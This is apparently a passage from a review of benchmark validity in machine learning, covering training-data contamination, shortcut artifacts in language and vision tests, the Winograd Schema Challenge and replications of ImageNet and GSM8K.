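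This is very strong evidence of a leak. To test whether it explained Qwen's earlier gains, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, Qwen improved steadily only when the rewards were correct. They conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination rather than mathematical skill. That probably goes a little too far, since long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more ways than being new, and random rewards might bring out a skill that only competition problems call for. Qwen's MATH-500 score was unreliable, but the model did have mathematical skill. With correct rewards, it did better than Llama on the new arithmetic, and Wu and colleagues describe its performance on recent competition problems as superior.

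Spiesberger and colleagues could search real training data because the developers of the language model Olmo 3 publish theirs. They embedded all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the rest, then used a language model to judge the closest matches. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one copy in meaning, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team have described removed at most 6.5% of these copies.

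The judge's errors make the CodeForces figure less certain. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not copies. With 100 candidates per problem, an error rate of 1.4% would give 76% of problems a false match even if there were no copies. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, which should have removed many of these errors, but the result depends on how well it did so. The judge also missed some real copies. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of the closest matches there were copies.

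To measure the effect, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed copies into ordinary training data at the rate they had estimated for MBPP, about 4 per 10,000 examples for each item. In three different models, accuracy on the MuSR items without copies was then 10 to 11 points higher than after training without any copies. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because training without copies lowered its accuracy. The researchers found no natural copies of MuSR items in the data they searched, so the experiment shows what such a leak could do but doesn't estimate how inflated real MuSR scores are.

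The rule from CIFAR fails in cases like this because it depends on a leak helping only with the leaked items. Here the gain spread to items that had no copies, so deleting the contaminated items doesn't remove it, and the upper limit is unreliable.

### Estimating the effect

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, argues that researchers should measure the effect of contamination through controlled experiments. Singh wrote 2,048 programming tasks in which the model has to choose one of four values, and only a private list shows which is right. Singh then trained two versions of each model on the answers to different halves of the tasks, so that for every task one version had seen the answer and the other had not. The models scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, on tasks whose answers they had not seen, and 3.2 to 10.7 points higher on those whose answers they had. The gain persisted when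 Singh reworded the tasks.

Singh applied the extra training at reduced strength, which partly determined the size of these gains. But on the same database tasks, one model gained more than three times as much as the other, so critics cannot subtract a standard number of points when they discover a leak.

Xiao and Cheng estimated the effect in real models by comparing scores on the original items with scores on paraphrases. A model that has memorised an item should do better on the original wording, while a model with the skill should do equally well on both. They first tested this on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test itself produced a gap of 19 points, and training on legitimate practice material produced none. They then compared 47 public models on four tests. The original and paraphrased items gave almost identical rankings (correlation 0.997),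 and no model moved more than three places. The largest gap, 16 points, was for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

This is good evidence of which of these models is better, although they are several generations old. It is weaker evidence of whether a model passed. If leaks added ten points to every model's score, the ranking would still be correct, but some models would have passed only because of the leak. The method also misses leaks that spread to paraphrases, as they did in Singh's experiment. Xiao and Cheng found that models trained on the paraphrased test showed no sign of leakage until they were compared on newly written items.

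*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) found, across 13 tests and 7 models, that contamination may have a much larger effect than developers had reported. It judged word-matching measures of contamination by whether models did better on the items each measure flagged. But such comparisons can also overstate the effect. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have copies, so a model would do better on the contaminated problems even if it had learned nothing from the copies.

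Once critics have estimated how many points a leak added, they can compare that number with the margin by which the system passed. If the system passed by 3 points and a paraphrased version of the test suggests that the leak added 10, there is good reason to withdraw credit for the pass. If it passed by 20, the leak is still worth fixing, but it does not show that the pass was false.

### Would keeping tests secret help?

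In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose running AI tests like the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Test makers would keep the questions secret until the test begins, test every model under the same supervised conditions and regularly retire old questions. This would make it harder to train models on the test.

If high scores came mainly from leaked items, we might expect private tests to take longer to saturate than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 tests and found no meaningful difference between the two. This is only weak evidence that leakage isn't the main cause, because just 4 of the 60 tests were private. If two of those four had saturated, for example, the 95% interval for the true rate among private tests would run from about 7% to 93%. The study's index can also count a test as saturated when its top scores are close together but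 low.

Expert curation seemed to help more. Tests that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as ARC-AGI, had lasted a long time. But the researchers warn that age may explain part of the difference, because the crowdsourced tests in the sample were older on average and older tests tended to be more saturated. Experts may also write harder questions.

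Even when a test's items are secret, developers can train on problems of the same kind. The MuSR experiment suggests that this could raise scores on items the model has never seen. Private tests might therefore saturate because models are getting better, or because developers have learned what the questions are like. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but it gives reason not to infer a leak from saturation alone. Together with the small effects in CIFAR and the large ones for Qwen, it suggests that leakage matters a great deal for some models on some tests, but that we shouldn't assume high scores are mostly due to leakage.

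### When practice is learning

Students prepare for exams by working through past papers, and most people regard that as learning. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) compares how developers train models for benchmarks with exam-centred schooling, and argues that contamination blurs the line between preparing for the test and acquiring a general ability.

How much an overlap with the training data matters depends on what the score is supposed to show. Yang and colleagues count an overlap involving a question about the meat in a Reuben sandwich, where the matching training text describes the sandwich and then asks the same question. The answer can't be worked out by reasoning, and reading it somewhere is the normal way to learn it, so the overlap does less damage to a test of general knowledge than it would to a test of reasoning. Yang and colleagues also found two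 GSM8K problems, one in the training set and one in the test set, that tell the same story about family members' ages with different names and numbers. A model that has learned the method from the first can solve the second. Its success supports the claim that it can solve familiar types of word problem, but is poor evidence that it can find a method for itself. Yang and colleagues leave open whether such pairs are contamination.

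Gulliksen's test for coaching is whether practice also improves work outside the exam. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of MBPP problems, its score on HumanEval rose from 55% to 67%, which looks like learning to program. Training it on copies of MuSR problems did not improve its score on TrueDetective, a separate test of solving mysteries, so that training looks more like preparation for one exam. But Olmo 3 initially scored only 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show improvement. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend choosing a comparison test on which the model already scores well above chance.

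They also consider the objection that none of this matters in practice. Developers may aim to cover every common task in training, and a model that has practised everything its users need could be very useful even if it generalises poorly. They accept this but reply that developers should then say they are no longer testing on unfamiliar problems. They warn readers not to take the findings as debunking what language models can do, since they think the gains are real but partly shallow.

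A lawyer who passes the bar exam has usually practised on many similar questions, and we still take the pass as evidence of legal skill. A critic who discounts a model's pass because it practised on similar questions should discount human scores too, or give evidence that practice teaches people something more general. For example, the critic could train people and models on the same MuSR stories and see which get better at solving other mysteries.

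## Experiments that expose shortcuts in language and vision tests

If a test's items contain a shortcut, a model can pass without the ability the test is meant to measure, even if it never saw the items before. Researchers look for shortcuts in two main ways. They can remove information the task should require, such as the passage in a reading test, and see whether a model still scores well. They can also write items on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

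### Removing part of the question

Much of the early work concerned natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Paid online workers wrote the second sentences for SNLI, a large test of this kind. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

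Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences alone (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). The correct answer should be impossible to identify without the caption, but the classifier got 67% of SNLI right, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, a more varied test, the classifier scored about 53%, compared with 35% for always giving the most common answer. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports a similar experiment on ten datasets, in which models that saw only the second sentence clearly beat that baseline on six.

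The workers had left clues in the sentences they wrote. Their instructions included the caption "Two dogs are running through a field". The example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and the example of a possible one was about puppies running to catch a stick. Many workers seem to have followed this pattern, making true sentences by replacing specific words with general ones and possible sentences by adding a purpose. For false sentences they often used words like "nobody" or "cat", the latter probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

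These clues would have been a fault in the test even if every model had failed it. To measure their effect, Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI into easy items, which their classifier had answered correctly without the caption, and hard ones. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap supports their conclusion that the field had overestimated these models, but it justifies only a lower estimate of the ability. A model that relied on exactly the same clues as the classifier would have got every hard item wrong, so the score of 72.7% is also good evidence that the model was using the captions.

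Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if test makers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear mostly in the other two categories and become a new clue. They suggest balancing clues across the answers instead.

A model's failure on partial items doesn't prove that a test is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made a version of SNLI with a code word in each sentence, so that the answer could be worked out only from both code words together. A model that sees one sentence can only guess on this test, while a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either. They also found a subtler clue in the real SNLI. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, scored 70.1% from the second sentence alone and 74.6% when it also saw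 the last noun of the first sentence, which is a photo caption. For example, the word "camera" helped it judge correctly that a sentence about a crying boy contradicted the caption. The most similar training examples were about children smiling at cameras.

### Whether a model used the shortcut

Gururangan and colleagues' classifier relied on the clues because it was given only the second sentence. A model trained on both sentences may have learned to use both. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) describes an experiment in which models trained on complete MultiNLI items had to answer without the first sentence. BERT and two similar models scored about 35%, no better than always giving the most common answer, while an older type of network scored 45%.

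This suggests that BERT relied on the clues less than the older network did. But the shortened items were unlike anything the models had seen in training, and BERT may have just given the same answer every time. The clues could still have influenced it when it was given both sentences.

A better method is to change only the suspected clue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a proposal by Srikanth and Rudinger to test models on altered versions of the same item. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this idea to models that read the record of an AI agent's failed task and identify where the error occurred. The experiment moves a clue elsewhere in the record without moving the error, so any change in the model's answer is due to the clue.

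Critics who want to withdraw credit for a pass need this second kind of evidence, because a classifier's success with a clue shows only that the test is flawed.

### Answering without the picture

Vision tests have had the same problem. Feng and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Goyal and colleagues found that a model could answer many of the questions in VQA, a set of questions about images, without using the images. Other researchers found similar faults in tests of conversation about images and of visual navigation. Gururangan and colleagues mention a case in which systems meant to find the object described by a phrase did well without using the phrase.

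*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) describes how test makers responded. One revised test, VQA-CP, divides the questions so that the common answers in training differ from those in the test. For instance, most bananas might be yellow in the training pictures but green in the test pictures. A model that guesses from the question alone would then usually be wrong.

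Newer tests such as MMMU take many of their questions from exams, textbooks and websites, which may also be in a model's training data. A model might answer such a question without the picture because the wording reveals the answer, because it knows the subject well enough, or because it saw the question and its answer in training. In the first two cases the item is a poor test of vision for people as well as models, but in the third it may still be a good test for a system that hasn't seen it. Giving the questions without pictures to people who know the subject would help to tell these cases apart.

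Subtracting a model's score without pictures from its score with them also doesn't measure its visual ability. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right with the pictures and 40 without. It might have been able to answer those 40 by looking at the pictures too. If it got all 40 right again with the pictures, it also got 30 of the other 60 right, which is half of the questions on which the pictures could have improved its score.

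### Items on which the shortcut fails

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI followed the crude rule that the first sentence implies the second if it contains all the second's words. The rule works for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge". It fails if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". MultiNLI's training data contained 2,158 examples that fitted the rule and only 261 that broke it, so training put little pressure on a model to learn anything better.

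McCoy and colleagues generated HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, to test this rule and two narrower versions of it. On half of the pairs the rule gives the wrong answer. BERT and three other models were almost always right where the rule worked, but where it failed, most of their scores were below 10%. A model that merely found the sentences confusing should have guessed and scored about 50%, so scores near zero are strong evidence that the models were following something like the rule. McCoy and colleagues had also tried to make the test fair, for example by using only verbs that appeared in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the training data.

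The results are better evidence about the training than about what BERT could learn. Other research had found that BERT could tell the subject of a sentence from its object, and the models did better on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added similar examples to their training data. The MultiNLI scores still showed that the models could label ordinary sentence pairs like those they had trained on, but were poor evidence that the models had learned the rules of inference.

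In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) used the same approach on a test where BERT's best run scored 77%, just below the 80% average for untrained people. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the test-taker chooses which of two statements makes the argument work. Niven and Kao noticed that the correct statement often contained the word "not". They added a second version of every item with the opposite claim, which made the other statement correct.

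| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim made | Google is not a harmful monopoly | The opposite: Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason given | People can choose not to use Google | The same |
| Statement A | Other search engines do not redirect to Google | The same |
| Statement B | All other search engines redirect to Google | The same |
| Correct answer | A | B |
| Answer of a system that looks for "not" | A (right) | A (wrong) |

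A system that looks only at the two statements will choose the same one both times, so it will get one item right in every pair and score 50%, whatever words it relies on. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original items and tested it on the balanced set, its best run scored 53% and its average was 50%.

The word "not" can't fully explain BERT's score. It appeared in exactly one of the two statements in 77% of the original test items, and that statement was correct in only 52% of those cases. A system that followed "not" and otherwise guessed would have scored 0.77 × 0.52 + 0.23 × 0.50, or about 52%. BERT reached 71% in its best run with only the two statements, so it must have found other clues. Niven and Kao account for the last six points by adding the gains in the best run from restoring the reason (four points) and the claim (two points). That sum is unreliable because BERT's average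 score was lower with the reason restored than without it. The result on the balanced set is much better evidence.

The revision also kept to the original test's design, in which the wrong statement in each item was meant to support the opposite claim. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) reports that the test's makers had added mirrored items to the training data. Their models then did no better than guessing, which they took as a sign that word clues could not solve the task. But they hadn't mirrored the test items, so those items still contained clues that BERT could use.

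Niven and Kao report no human scores on the mirrored items, which may be harder for people too. For example, "People can choose not to use Google" is an odd reason for calling Google a harmful monopoly, and readers have to take it as a concession. People would probably still do far better than 50%, but a fair comparison would include their score. Niven and Kao's conclusion that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension" can apply only to BERT after training on about 1,200 of these items, and it is no evidence about the much stronger models that came later.

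### The Winograd Schema Challenge

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed an alternative to the Turing test. Instead of trying to pass as human in conversation, a machine has to identify what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a system that ignores the changed word should score 50%.

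They also required the items to be "Google-proof", meaning that simple statistics about which words occur together should not give the answer. In one sentence they rejected, a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. They replaced the racecar with a delivery truck because people often mention racecars and speed together.

They said clearly that a system that answered correctly would very probably be showing "behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people". They were less clear about which methods were acceptable, and either side of the later dispute could have quoted them. If statistical methods turned out to work better than explicit knowledge, they wrote, "so be it". But they also wrote that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything like reasoning, would violate the spirit of the test.

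Other researchers doubted from the start that a pass would mean so much. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a February 2011 email to Davis in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence without making progress on understanding. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested requiring systems to explain their answers.

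Systems did badly for several years. The best entry in a 2016 contest scored 58%, and NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* records that nobody won a prize. In 2018 Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, found that 37 of the 273 standard items broke the rule against items solvable by word association. One combination of language models got 84% of those items right but only 61% of the rest. When the researchers swapped the names in sentences where this should not affect the difficulty, its accuracy on them fell from 63% to 53%.

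Scores on the old test then rose quickly, from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% in November. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) reported the 90.1% score in *WinoGrande*, but questioned in the same paper whether such scores showed common sense. They built a new test of about 44,000 similar problems, including training material. Training on it helped their model reach 90.1% on the old test, but the best model scored only 79.1% on the new one, compared with 94% for people.

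Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, argued that much of the apparent progress was not progress in common sense. They gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, got 89.7% of the original sentences right but only 79.4% of the pairs. These figures imply that each of its 28 mistakes fell in a different pair, so it gave the same answer to both sentences in those pairs and missed the effect of the changed word. This rule can lower people's scores too, since someone who got 95% of the sentences right would get between 90% and 95% of the pairs.

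They also removed the two nouns from each sentence, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". RoBERTa still chose the right noun 61% of the time, so the items contained clues, though not enough to explain a score of 90%.

Elazar and colleagues' strongest claim is that models perform at random when they have had no training on such problems. The evidence is mixed. The best model without such training got both sentences right in 21% of the WinoGrande pairs, where random guessing would give 25%. But it got 58% of the original Winograd pairs right, and 55% after the items flagged by Trichelair and colleagues were removed. Elazar and colleagues attribute this to remaining clues, but RoBERTa got only 34% of those unflagged pairs right when the nouns were removed and it had only the other clues to use. The claim of random performance therefore depends on WinoGrande being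 the fairer test.

Leaked answers are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kocijan and colleagues report that in June 2019 a system scored 89% on a version of the test called WNLI, whose test items came from a previously unreleased collection.

The objections that people raised after the pass were partly old and partly new.

| Objection | Date | Relative to the 2019 pass |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers could solve these items with tricks and no understanding | 2011 | Before |
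| Systems should have to explain their answers | 2013 | Before |
| Word association gives away some answers | Prohibited in 2012, measured in 2018 | Before |
| Systems should have to get both sentences of a pair right | 2020 | After |
| Training on thousands of similar items inflates the scores | 2021 | After |
| The items leave out whole areas of common sense, such as ethics | 2022 | After |

Hofstadter could doubt the pass without moving the goalposts, since he had said in advance that it wouldn't convince him. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern had said that a pass would convince them. Davis and Morgenstern later co-wrote the 2022 paper, a good example of people withdrawing a conclusion while openly acknowledging that they had held it. The paper concludes that solving the items did not require common sense, and that the original arguments for the test were not solid enough.

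Their case that the systems lacked common sense is weaker. They cite nonsensical answers from language models, which are relevant, but also errors by speech recognition and vision systems, which had not passed the test. They suggest that future tests might ask for free-form answers about long documents, but they don't say what score would persuade them.

Later models have weakened the objection about training on similar items. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists a WinoGrande score of 87.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model that was given only a few examples in its prompt. That is higher than the best specially trained model scored in 2019. The result isn't conclusive, because researchers usually report scores on a part of WinoGrande whose answers are public and may have leaked into training data. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the failures of 2019 and 2021 aren't good evidence about current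 models.

### Selecting items that models fail

Sakaguchi and colleagues used adversarial filtering to remove shortcuts from WinoGrande. They trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of their problems, then used it to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers. They trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and discarded problems that the classifiers usually got right. After repeating this many times, they had about 12,000 problems left.

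Some of the discarded problems had shortcuts. In one, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. A system can work out that "them" means the balls by matching two positive words, "exciting" and "loved". But the filter can't separate problems that are easy for RoBERTa because of a shortcut from those that are easy because RoBERTa has the relevant knowledge. Gururangan and colleagues make a similar point about SNLI, where some easy items depend on knowing that a dog is an animal, which is a legitimate part of the task.

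Bowman and Dahl objected in 2021 that this kind of selection biases a test against the models used to build it. RoBERTa helped choose the problems in WinoGrande and was then one of the main models tested on it. A later model with the same ability but different weaknesses could score higher simply because it wasn't used as the filter, and this would look like progress.

The comparison with people can also be unfair. Sakaguchi and colleagues kept a problem only if at least two of three human checkers answered it correctly. This is a sensible way to remove ambiguous problems, but it means they selected problems people could solve and then filtered out ones that were easy for machines. Suppose people and a model each get 80% of 1,000 problems right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If test makers keep only the problems the people got right and the model got wrong, about 160 will remain. The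 people will score 100% on these and the model 0%, although they did equally well on the full set. WinoGrande's filter was much less extreme, so this example doesn't show how much of its 15-point gap came from selection.

Filtering against weak models can also leave shortcuts for stronger ones. In the SWAG test, a system chooses the most plausible next sentence from four options. The wrong answers were written by machine and filtered to make them hard to spot. When Trichelair and colleagues hid the opening sentence and gave BERT only the four options, it still chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 81% when it could read the opening.

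Test makers can reduce these problems by also publishing scores on the unfiltered items and by checking the test with models and people that were not involved in selecting the items.

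## Rebuilding the test: fresh copies and altered versions

Critics who doubt a test's original items can build a second test and see whether the systems pass again. A fresh copy uses new items made the same way as the originals, so a system with the ability should score about the same on it. An altered version changes the original items, for example by swapping the numbers in a word problem, to find out whether a system depends on something that shouldn't matter. Both designs have exposed inflated scores. But the second test can also have faults, which may discredit a genuine pass.

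### A second ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that a system has to sort into 1,000 categories, such as goldfish and thrones. By 2019 researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test pictures for almost ten years, so it was reasonable to suspect that the best classifiers had become good at those particular pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by rebuilding both tests. They took new pictures from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions and ran a wide range of existing classifiers on the new tests.

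Every classifier did worse on the new pictures, by about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Their ranking hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show.

| Classifier | Original pictures (% correct) | New pictures (% correct) | Rank, original to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 to 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 to 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 to 21 |
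| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 to 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 to 64 |

The newest and best classifiers tended to lose the least, which is evidence against tuning as the cause of the fall, because researchers had had the most chances to tune them. On CIFAR-10, a classifier's new score was roughly 1.69 times its old score minus 72.7, so one that had scored 90% fell to about 79%, while one at 95% fell to about 88%. Recht and colleagues admit that this doesn't rule out tuning that inflated every score by the same amount. Leaked pictures probably explain little of the fall on CIFAR-10, where near-duplicates had barely affected the scores.

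Recht and colleagues suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder. ImageNet's makers had asked paid online workers which candidate pictures belonged to a given category. Recht and colleagues did the same, with at least ten workers per picture. They call the share of workers who pick a picture its selection frequency, a rough guide to how easy the picture is to recognise. They then built three versions of the new test, each using selection frequency differently.

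| How they chose the new pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked them | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten that workers picked most often in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions drew on the same source, and the researchers had removed wrong labels by hand. Someone could still have published the first version as proof that classifiers were overrated, or the third as proof that they weren't. Recht and colleagues had a good reason to treat the first as their main result, because its selection frequency was closest to the 71% they had measured for the original pictures.

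### Why the matched pictures were harder

The problem was the matching. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, point out that ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how many people would pick a picture. ImageNet's makers had already removed most of the doubtful pictures, but the new candidates from the photo site Flickr probably still included many. When a doubtful candidate got too many votes by chance, it was matched with a clear picture from ImageNet.

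An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 90% of workers would pick a clear picture and 60% would pick a doubtful one. Clear pictures make up 80% of ImageNet and 20% of the Flickr candidates. Now one picture from each collection gets 8 votes out of 10. A clear picture gets exactly 8 votes 19.4% of the time, and a doubtful one 12.1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the ImageNet picture is clear is

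(0.80 × 0.194) / (0.80 × 0.194 + 0.20 × 0.121) ≈ 86.5%,

while for the Flickr picture it is

(0.20 × 0.194) / (0.20 × 0.194 + 0.80 × 0.121) ≈ 28.6%.

If we showed the two pictures to many more workers, we should expect about 86% to pick the ImageNet picture and 69% to pick the Flickr one, even though both pictures received identical votes at first.

Engstrom and colleagues tested this explanation by mixing pictures from both tests and showing each one to 40 new workers. These workers picked the original pictures 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time, whereas the first measurement had put the new pictures two points ahead. The original data also supported the explanation. When they repeated the matching with votes from only five workers per picture, which are noisier, the gap in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

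They then estimated how the classifiers would have done on properly matched pictures by giving more weight to new pictures with high selection frequencies, until the mix of frequencies was the same as in the original test.

| Estimate | Remaining fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting with the 40 workers' votes | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a correction for the noise in 40 votes | 4.6 points |
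| A statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

The third estimate uses the jackknife, which leaves out one worker at a time to see how much the answer depends on the number of workers. The published figures imply that losing one worker widened the gap by only about 0.028 points. The jackknife multiplies that by 39 to estimate the error that would disappear with unlimited workers, which gives 1.1 points. Engstrom and colleagues prefer the last estimate, a separate calculation, because the jackknife probably still corrects too little.

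So about 8 of the 11.7 points came from how Recht and colleagues had chosen the pictures. Deducting the full 11.7 points from the classifiers' scores would have penalized them mostly for a fault in the second test. The correction also removed the apparent advantage of the better classifiers, because each point of improvement on the original pictures now went with 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new ones. Tuning would have pushed that figure below 1, so there was still no sign of it.

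### Were the new pictures harder for people?

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, gave 1,000 pictures from each test to five people who had trained for the task. Any valid label counted as correct, since many pictures contain several objects. For instance, one photograph officially labeled "picket fence" shows a wedding party in front of the fence.

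| | Original pictures (%) | New pictures (%) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Average of the five people | 95.2 | 94.6 | 0.6 |

The people did about equally well on both tests. The best classifier matched the average person on the original pictures but was 5 points behind on the new ones. All five people co-wrote the paper, and three of them had helped decide which labels were valid before taking a six-month break. But the other two had never seen the pictures, and their scores also fell by less than a point.

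This is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' correction. The new pictures differed from the old ones in a way that affected how paid workers voted when looking through grids of 48. People who had trained for months could cope with the difference, but the classifiers could not. The fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the classifiers had a weakness the old pictures had not revealed, but poor evidence that the old scores were false.

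Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute much more of the fall to pictures with several valid labels. By their count, about 48% of the new pictures have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the originals. When they accepted any valid label, the fall for their 315 classifiers shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11, and 78 classifiers lost less than a point. But the two sets of labels came from different projects, and the gap would narrow if the people who relabelled the new pictures were more willing to accept extra labels. Shankar and colleagues' result is more reliable on this question because the same reviewers judged both sets of pictures. Every classifier they tested still lost 5 to 8 points.

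Label errors can also mislead critics who build a harder test by keeping only pictures that classifiers get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports such an experiment on the new ImageNet pictures. Classifiers not used in the selection got 72% of the whole set right, but only 23% of the selected pictures. On the selected pictures whose labels had held up under checking, they got 45% right.

### New school mathematics problems

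*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a fresh copy of the school mathematics test GSM8K, with 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. The problem writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This removed about a third of the first 2,108 problems. Models do worse with larger numbers, so the team also dropped problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

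Two checks compared the difficulty of GSM1k, the copy, with that of GSM8K, the original. In the first, people tried to spot the one new problem among five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In the second, fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems. With so few people, the second check could have missed a difference of 10% in either direction. It also measured speed more than accuracy.

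The models' results are some evidence that GSM1k isn't simply harder than GSM8K. The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. But the leading models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, did about equally well on both tests. If GSM1k were simply harder, their scores should have fallen too, though added difficulty would show less in models that already get nearly every problem right.

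The drops justify lowering some scores but not withdrawing them. Phi-2's score dropped 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model over 25 times its size. Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the leading models' scores didn't drop. The models' developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just that model.

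They kept the new problems private to prevent another leak, but promised to publish them in June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. Outsiders could then check the revised test.

### Leaked items and practice on the task

Leaked problems don't fully explain the drops in score on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, which should be higher if the model was trained on it. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but there were clear exceptions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data, but their scores hardly dropped. One version of Mistral, trained to reason about mathematics, had a large drop although there was little sign that it had been trained on the test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected training problems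 that resemble GSM8K, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as using knowledge of a test's tasks during training, and distinguish it from leakage. For example, one GSM1k problem is to find the price Lee must get for 6 shares, bought at $40 each, to make $24. Training a model on that problem would be leakage, but training it on a thousand other problems about buying and selling would be training on the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as malpractice, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models whose developers did different amounts of it.

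On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, newer models appeared to score higher than older ones for the same amount of computing power. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for differences in practice by training every model on the same task-specific material before testing it, and the advantage disappeared. Most "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, also largely vanished with this adjustment.

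If a model does as well on a fresh copy of a test as on the original, we can be fairly confident that it didn't pass by memorising items. But the copy can't detect practice that helps with every problem of the same type, so we still don't know how the model would do on an unfamiliar type.

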